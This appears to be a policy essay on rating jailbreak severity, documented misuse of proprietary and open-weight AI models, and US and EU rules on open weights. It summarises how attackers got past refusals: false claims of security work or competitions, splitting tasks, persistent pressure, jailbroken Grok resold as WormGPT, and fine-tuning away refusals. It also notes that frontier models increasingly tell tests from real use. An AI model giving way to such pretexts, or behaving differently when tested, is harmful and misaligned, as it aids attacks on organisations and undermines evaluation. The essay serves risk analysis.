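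### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that people had no agreed way to describe how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were three times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

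An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes an attacker well beyond existing tools and speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs little skill with language models and few attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

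Capability gain depends partly on how reliable the output is. If a jailbreak produces many wrong answers and only an expert can pick out the right ones, the score falls because the attacker still needs that expertise. The jailbreak tax therefore lowers a finding's severity, at least for attacks where checking the answers takes skill.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level and can raise it but not lower it. The assessor might raise it because a single output is dangerous in itself (for example, a new critical flaw in widely used software), because the developer can't fix the problem soon, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another one.

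If the capability gain is zero, the other scores are not added and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. Under this rule, Amazon's bypass is CJS-0 if eight other models can do the same thing, because the gain is then zero.

But the result depends heavily on that one judgement. Suppose an assessor gave the bypass 1 for breadth, 2 for ease and 3 for discoverability, which seems reasonable for a simple request that newspapers have printed. If the capability gain is 0, those six points don't count. If it is 1, perhaps because Fable 5 was quicker or more reliable than the other models, they all count and the total is 7. An assessor who suspected that the technique would work on harder flaws might give a higher score still. The scale turns the June dispute into a clearer question about what the jailbreak adds, but answering it still requires testing, and the only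 published test in this case came from the company that owned the model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want an independent organisation to do the grading.

The obvious template for rating jailbreaks is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10 and decide which to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem that will never be fully solved needs a standard measure of severity. Unlike a flaw's base CVSS score, however, a jailbreak's severity changes over time, as in the Log4Shell example. A jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's skill at attacking networks would have helped attackers a great deal in July. It would now score much lower for that task, because attackers can download the similarly skilled Kimi K3.1 Pro.

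In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own jailbreak rating, modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating covers capability gain, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which correspond closely to the first three of Anthropic's criteria. Amazon's bypass would presumably score high on ease and very low on capability gain, so its overall grade would depend on whether a zero for capability gain overrides the other scores, as it does on Anthropic's scale.

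### Recorded attacks with proprietary models

Amazon's researchers were testing a system and meant no harm. Records of malicious use come from police, security companies and developers' threat reports. Some of the best-documented attacks used proprietary models.

The most detailed case is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious activity by a group that it believes, with high confidence, worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a few of them.

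The attackers used two simple tricks to get past Claude's refusals. They pretended to work for a legitimate security firm, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless separately. A false claim about the user was also one of the three methods that worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro in FAR.AI's tests.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. The model examined networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, at a speed no human team could match. It also sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download, and there was little sign of new techniques, so Claude seems to have contributed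 mainly labour and speed.

Some security researchers doubted how autonomous the attacks were. They complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses or samples of malicious code, that other defenders could use to check its account. The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret, because a few human decisions about whom to attack and when to escalate may matter more than thousands of routine steps.

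Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it. Claude helped to break into the networks, choose which data to take and decide how much money to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. This case is closer to uplift in the usual sense than the espionage case is, because one person did what would normally take a team.

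In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. The firm Gambit Security had found the hacker's conversations with the model. Claude at first objected that the requests looked malicious, but the hacker kept trying and eventually got it to help.

Amazon's security team described a less skilled attacker the same month in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). A Russian-speaking criminal or small group used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. They tried weak passwords on devices left exposed to the internet and did not exploit any flaw in the devices. When they met a well-defended network, they usually gave up and moved on. AI let people with limited skills attack on a large scale,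 but it didn't make them good at difficult attacks. This fits the RAND trial, where AI seemed to help novices more with starting an attack than with finishing it.

Other cases are less dramatic. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. It concluded that they mostly used AI to do familiar things faster and had gained no new offensive abilities from its models. Google's threat intelligence team reported in November 2025 that Gemini had refused to help a hacker linked to China, but did help after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition.

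Police in Las Vegas found that the man who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives beforehand. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him warnings and information that was already public. By that account, the model contributed little and he did not need a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a more worrying report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models to get help with repairing weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. They also write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but they give no evidence in either case of how much the answers helped.

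### Recorded attacks with open-weight models

In the clearest espionage case involving an open-weight model, the model provided much simpler help. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that Russian hackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. Once on a victim's computer, the malware used a hosting company's copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for collecting documents and information about the machine.

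A competent programmer could have written those commands in minutes. Keeping them out of the program may have helped the hackers, because antivirus software might have recognised them there. The hackers didn't need a frontier model, and they probably didn't need to remove any refusals either, because a request to list or copy files looks ordinary.

Criminals also sell chatbots advertised as having no restrictions. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two that used the name WormGPT. One was the proprietary model Grok with instructions that bypassed its safeguards, and the other was based on the open-weight model Mixtral. Customers could get much the same service from either, but only the Grok version depended on a provider that could cut off access.

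In August 2025, the security company ESET found a research prototype of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The program was designed to use OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write its code during an attack. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it. It had never attacked anyone, but it showed that such a program was possible.

The largest body of evidence on misuse of open-weight models concerns images and video, not hacking. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, confirmed 1,286 AI-made abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024. Its analysts believe that offenders often fine-tune freely available models on real abuse material. The model makes the harmful product itself, so it contributes much more than in the Ukrainian case.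 A provider that controlled the model could have blocked both the fine-tuning and the requests.

### Why these records favour open-weight models

An attack is recorded only if somebody notices it, and the two kinds of model differ greatly in who can notice. The number of attacks above therefore doesn't by itself show that criminals and spies prefer proprietary models for hacking.

| Case | Model | How it came to light |
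|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Claude | Anthropic monitored its own service |
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Claude | Anthropic monitored its own service |
| Theft of Mexican government data | Claude | A security firm found the hacker's conversations |
| Attacks on 600 network devices | Several commercial services | The attackers left their files on an unprotected server |
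| Malicious software sent to Ukrainian officials | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Investigators examined the program |
| WormGPT chatbots | Grok and Mixtral | The sellers advertised them |
| Abuse videos | Freely available video models | The videos circulated online |

A provider can read and count its customers' requests, but nobody has comparable records for a model that an attacker runs on their own machine. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic accused Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges, a figure that no outsider could have calculated. Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

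The open-weight hacking case came to light only because investigators could read instructions in the attackers' program for contacting an AI hosting company. If the attackers had used a private copy of the model to write the same commands in advance, the victims' computers would have held only the finished commands, with nothing to show that AI had written them.

The effect on the totals can be large. Let *N* be the true number of attacks with one kind of model and *d* the share that somebody detects, attributes to AI and reports. Then

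recorded attacks = *N* × *d*.

Suppose there were 200 attacks with each kind of model, and *d* was 30% for proprietary models and 2% for open-weight ones. The public record would contain 60 attacks with proprietary models and four with open-weight ones, a ratio of 15 to one, even though the true numbers were equal. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The records are also uneven among providers. A company that investigates misuse and publishes its findings will appear to have a more abused product than one that doesn't investigate. Claude's prominence in the table may reflect Anthropic's openness, its popularity with hackers as a programming tool, or both. A threat report can also serve the company's interests by advertising a capable model and a watchful security team. Providers also see only what happens on their own service, so after banning an account, they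 usually can't tell whether its owner moved to an open-weight model.

The records are still enough to conclude that attackers have repeatedly got serious help from proprietary models by using simple deceptions, without the kind of universal jailbreak that takes experts many hours to find. Most of these cases happened before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced much stricter cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same deceptions might fail now. The espionage group risked getting caught by using Claude when it could have downloaded an open-weight model instead. It may have thought Claude was enough better to justify that risk, which would have been reasonable in September 2025, when open-weight models were further behind on hacking than they are now.

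The same group could now run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines instead. Moonshot published the weights only in November 2026. Anthropic took about two months to report the espionage case, even though it had the attackers' complete conversations, so attacks with a private copy of Kimi could easily go unreported for much longer.

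## Should open-weight models be treated as one class?

The main reason to treat all open-weight models as one class is that their developers can't see what people do with private copies, or take those copies back if a model proves more dangerous than expected. Moonshot, for example, can't do either with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But most open-weight models are too weak, or too similar to what people already have, to give an attacker much new help, which is the main reason not to treat them all alike.

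### The case for one class

Even supporters of open weights accept that release is permanent. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others signed, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. By contrast, Anthropic had kept Fable 5's weights private, so it could suspend the model for every customer on the day the government's order arrived. If the weights had been public, the order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but existing copies would have kept working.

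Permanence makes mistakes in testing more costly. Suppose developers overlook a dangerous ability in one release out of 50. The chance of at least one such mistake in 20 releases is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

A provider can correct the mistake in a proprietary model once somebody notices it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't. The one-in-50 rate is invented, but Tse and colleagues say that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is a reason to expect oversights.

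A model can also become more dangerous after release, because users can fine-tune it with methods that didn't exist when the developer tested it. Since open-weight models trail the proprietary frontier by only months, a rule that exempts them because they are weak today may soon be out of date.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which covers misuse for disinformation, phishing and attacks on critical infrastructure. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that guardrails offer open models little or no defence, partly because many developers include few guardrails.

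Hardly anyone, however, publicly argues for banning all open-weight models. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, says that nobody has admitted to leading the campaign against open weights. AISI limits its warning about irreversible misuse to models with dangerous capabilities. Tse and colleagues come closer to treating open-weight models as one class. They recommend that any open-weight model count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a proprietary one, because more people can modify it and nobody can revoke their access.

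### Whether irreversibility matters for a weak model

Let *m*ₜ be the extra harm that a release causes in month *t*, compared with a world in which the developer kept the weights private. The total is

*m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃ + …

The provider of a proprietary model can stop further harm by withdrawing the model. Harm from an open-weight model can continue indefinitely, but if the harm in each period is close to zero, the total will be small too. The harm also tends to shrink over time, because attackers move to better models. Someone who wants to build exploits in December 2026 has no reason to choose Llama 3.1 8B, so it hardly matters that Meta can't recall it.

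The time a model spends as the best downloadable one would stop shrinking if better models stopped coming out. If every government banned new open-weight releases tomorrow, Kimi K3.1 Pro might remain the best downloadable hacking model for years. This is a problem for the strategy in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is to wait for a first, limited disaster and let governments react. The essay expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, giving a visible warning. It acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and progress so fast, that there might be no attack between those two points. But even if a limited attack did come first, a ban then would leave attackers with the model used in it.

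A model far behind the frontier in general ability can also do serious, permanent damage. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that open models added considerably to the risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent. Users could fine-tune image generators to depict a particular person, and many of these generators ran on an iPhone or a MacBook.

How long the damage lasts also depends on the defenders. When Mozilla fixed the second flaw that GLM-5.3 had used against Firefox, that attack stopped working on updated browsers, even though every copy of GLM-5.3 still existed. There may be no equivalent fix in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that capable models might quickly help people weaponise pandemic-level viruses, while defending against such viruses would take years even in the best case.

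Proprietary weights can also leak, and a leak would be as permanent as a release. The programmer antirez argues that leaks are the real danger, since one person with access could copy a few terabytes of weights, possibly before the developer had finished testing. But a developer can try to prevent leaks, whereas a release is certain to make the weights public. The risk of leaks is therefore a reason for proprietary developers to improve their security, and doesn't show that releases are safe.

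### Working out what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk framework has six steps. The table applies them to Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox.

| Step | GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A hacker turns a published security fix into an attack before users update |
| Assess the risk without open models | Experts could already do this, and so could people with access to a frontier model |
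| Assess existing defences | Firefox has other protections, and the update closes the flaw |
| Look for evidence of added risk | GLM-5.3 broke all six versions tested, at about $1,000 per successful attack |
| Judge how easily defenders can respond | Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it |
| State the uncertainties | Specialists built the set-up, and a beginner might not manage it |

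Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but doesn't show by itself that open models increase the risk. In their own analysis, they rated the added risk from automated detection of software flaws as low, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3's results cast doubt on the second assumption for the strongest open-weight models, though it still seems safe for most others.

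Much of the case against treating open-weight models as one class rests on the framework, because its conclusion depends on the model and the harm. Most open-weight models are no more capable overall at release than an earlier open-weight model, so they probably give attackers nothing new. However, a general capability index can miss specialized hacking ability, such as that of GLM-5.3.

### The moving baseline

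Critics mostly object to comparing each release with the previous one instead of with no AI. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time without AI, and a rule allows any release that adds no more than two percentage points. Ten releases that each add one point would all pass, and the attack would then succeed 11% of the time. The third release would have failed if assessors had compared it with the original 1%.

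*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which of these comparisons they use. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes the same criticism of OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, which was based partly on a comparison with models already available. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open-weight release only against the previous one.

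*marginal risk is bs* also makes a moral objection. It imagines a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses with poor security, and points out that a second careless laboratory wouldn't make the first one's conduct acceptable. That is a good reason not to let a developer excuse itself by pointing at its competitors, but it doesn't make marginal risk the wrong measure of what one decision changes. If a regulator blocks a release, however reckless, and attackers use an equivalent model instead, the block has achieved little.

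A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It would also attribute risk created by earlier releases to the newest one. A fixed limit seems best suited to judging when total risk has become intolerable, and marginal risk to judging which decisions would reduce it.

Kapoor and colleagues don't present their framework as a complete guide to release. It doesn't cover how to weigh benefits against risks, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Irreversibility matters most for those dangers, because a developer that discovers one after release can't undo the release.

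### When proprietary models set a weak baseline

Nvidia argues in its letter that closed models aren't inherently safe, and Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that they are. The jailbreak tests support this. If an attacker can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for a few hundred dollars, an open-weight model with similar abilities adds less risk than it would if every proprietary model were as hard to jailbreak as Fable 5.

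This lowers the added risk today, but the proprietary model's weakness may not last as long as the open-weight model's. SpaceXAI could strengthen Grok's safeguards next month, and an open-weight model that had seemed redundant would then become attackers' best option. If the proprietary weakness is temporary, a comparison made on release day understates the effect of the open-weight release.

Proprietary developers can also excuse the risk of their own models by pointing to open-weight ones. Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June partly by showing that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. If proprietary developers compare their models with open-weight ones, and open-weight developers compare theirs with jailbroken proprietary ones, both can show that they add almost no risk, and neither has a reason to make its models safer.

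Some companies have written a version of this into their policies. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes safety frameworks that let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. One such release could lead several companies to lower their safeguards at the same time. GovAI also points out that companies can easily misjudge a competitor's model, and that accidental harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users even if deliberate attackers gain nothing new.

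Weak safeguards on proprietary models are therefore a poor justification for releasing a dangerous open-weight model. The proprietary safeguards need attention too, because attackers could still exploit whichever of the two problems was left unfixed.

### The US debate over a ban

Fortune (2024) reported that the US Commerce Department saw no need yet to restrict open weights. In 2026, the debate was mainly about Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the department had circulated draft rules against these models in 2025, but officials who feared stifling innovation blocked them. The idea returned in July because of Kimi K3.

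The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, relaying *The New York Times*, reports that officials discussed options including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. According to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta resisted. Both sides had money at stake, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to proprietary models that compete with free ones, and Nvidia sells the chips that run both.

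Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights. He also made the best practical argument against the proposal, that stopping legitimate US businesses from using Chinese models does nothing to stop criminals. Such a ban would have separated models by nationality, which is no better a guide to danger than openness. It would have treated Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a laptop, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and left American models such as Amazon Ergo alone.

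After the industry protested, the administration backed off. Mozilla says Washington "debated a ban and declined it", while The Decoder says more cautiously that the administration backed off "for now".

The government's testing plan also left out open-weight models at first. In June, President Trump signed an order for voluntary government reviews of advanced models before their release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the version officials showed companies on 4 August covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. That same day, officials told the industry they might add open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). By 13 August, they were reportedly preparing to do so (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026). No later decision seems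 to be public.

Adding open models to the voluntary testing plan would bring in American ones such as Ergo, but it would do less about the strongest, which are Chinese, because the plan depends on developers volunteering. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the plan "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". However, government institutes can also test models without developers volunteering, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights.

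### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models mainly by training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer can try to rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

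Openness exempts developers only from the lighter duties. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for authorities and downstream companies, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They lose these exemptions if the model has systemic risk, and must then test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, like any other developer of such a model. Incident reporting will be harder for them because they can't see most of what users do.

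Park (2026), in *Kimi K3’s Open Weights Are Live. The Proliferation Debate Just Got Concrete*, reports that Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. At about six calculations per active parameter per token, it crosses the threshold after

10^25 / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably passed that threshold with its further training. Qwen3.8 27B would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach it, even if all its parameters were active, so it may well fall short. In these two cases, the threshold seems to separate a strong open-weight model from a much weaker one, which a rule based only on openness could not do.

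A compute threshold works less well for models that gain their abilities with little compute. Epoch AI explains that developers now rely heavily on distillation and on training with AI-written data, which can add capability that the usual compute count leaves out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warns that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous while some trained with a lot may not be, and that more efficient training weakens the link between compute and danger over time. A small model with intensive security training might fall below the threshold, and the Commission could then designate it only if it matched the most advanced models. Epoch AI has also projected that a fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary models as training compute grows.

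The gap is larger for modified models. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with exactly 10^25 calculations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 300 million tokens, the amount used in the strongest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, would take about 1.9 × 10^20, less than one ten-thousandth of that. Removing refusals takes much less compute than that, so a person who strips Kimi's refusals and republishes the model would be far below the threshold.

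The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Rules that follow test results

A third approach bases the rules on what a model can do in tests. Amodei wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, sort open-weight models into three zones. Developers would release green models in full, release yellow ones in stages or to approved users, and suspend the release of red ones.

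| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on US businesses using Chinese open-weight models | Legitimate use of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 27B alike | Criminals' copies, Amazon Ergo and jailbroken proprietary models |
| US voluntary testing, as of 4 August | The leading closed American models | Every open-weight model |
| EU compute threshold | Probably Kimi K3.1 Pro | Small specialist models, unless designated, and people who strip refusals |
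| Testing by capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, for hacking | Dangers without a good test, and developers who refuse to take part |

Testing by capability fits the evidence best, because it can distinguish between two open-weight models as well as between an open model and a closed one. The evaluator of an open-weight model should still remove its refusals first, assume that attackers will fine-tune it, and leave a wider margin for error, since the weights can't be recalled after release. Open-weight models therefore belong in one class only for how they are tested, and the results would still vary from one model to the next.

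The approach depends on the quality of the tests, and there are hardly any public results on dangerous biology for open-weight models. Enforcement is also a weak point. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, including in China, and thinks a shared interest in preventing biological weapons might make this possible.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first giving it to vetted security partners, then widening access, and finally publishing the weights. This gave the partners time to prepare, but the published model could still break Firefox. A staged release protects people only if defenders use the extra time and the developer is willing to stop when the tests go badly.

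Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the proprietary frontier. This saves effort, but it again judges models against a moving baseline. If the frontier keeps advancing, a model as skilled at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro could soon count as well below it and get only a light check, although it would be just as able to attack a company's network.
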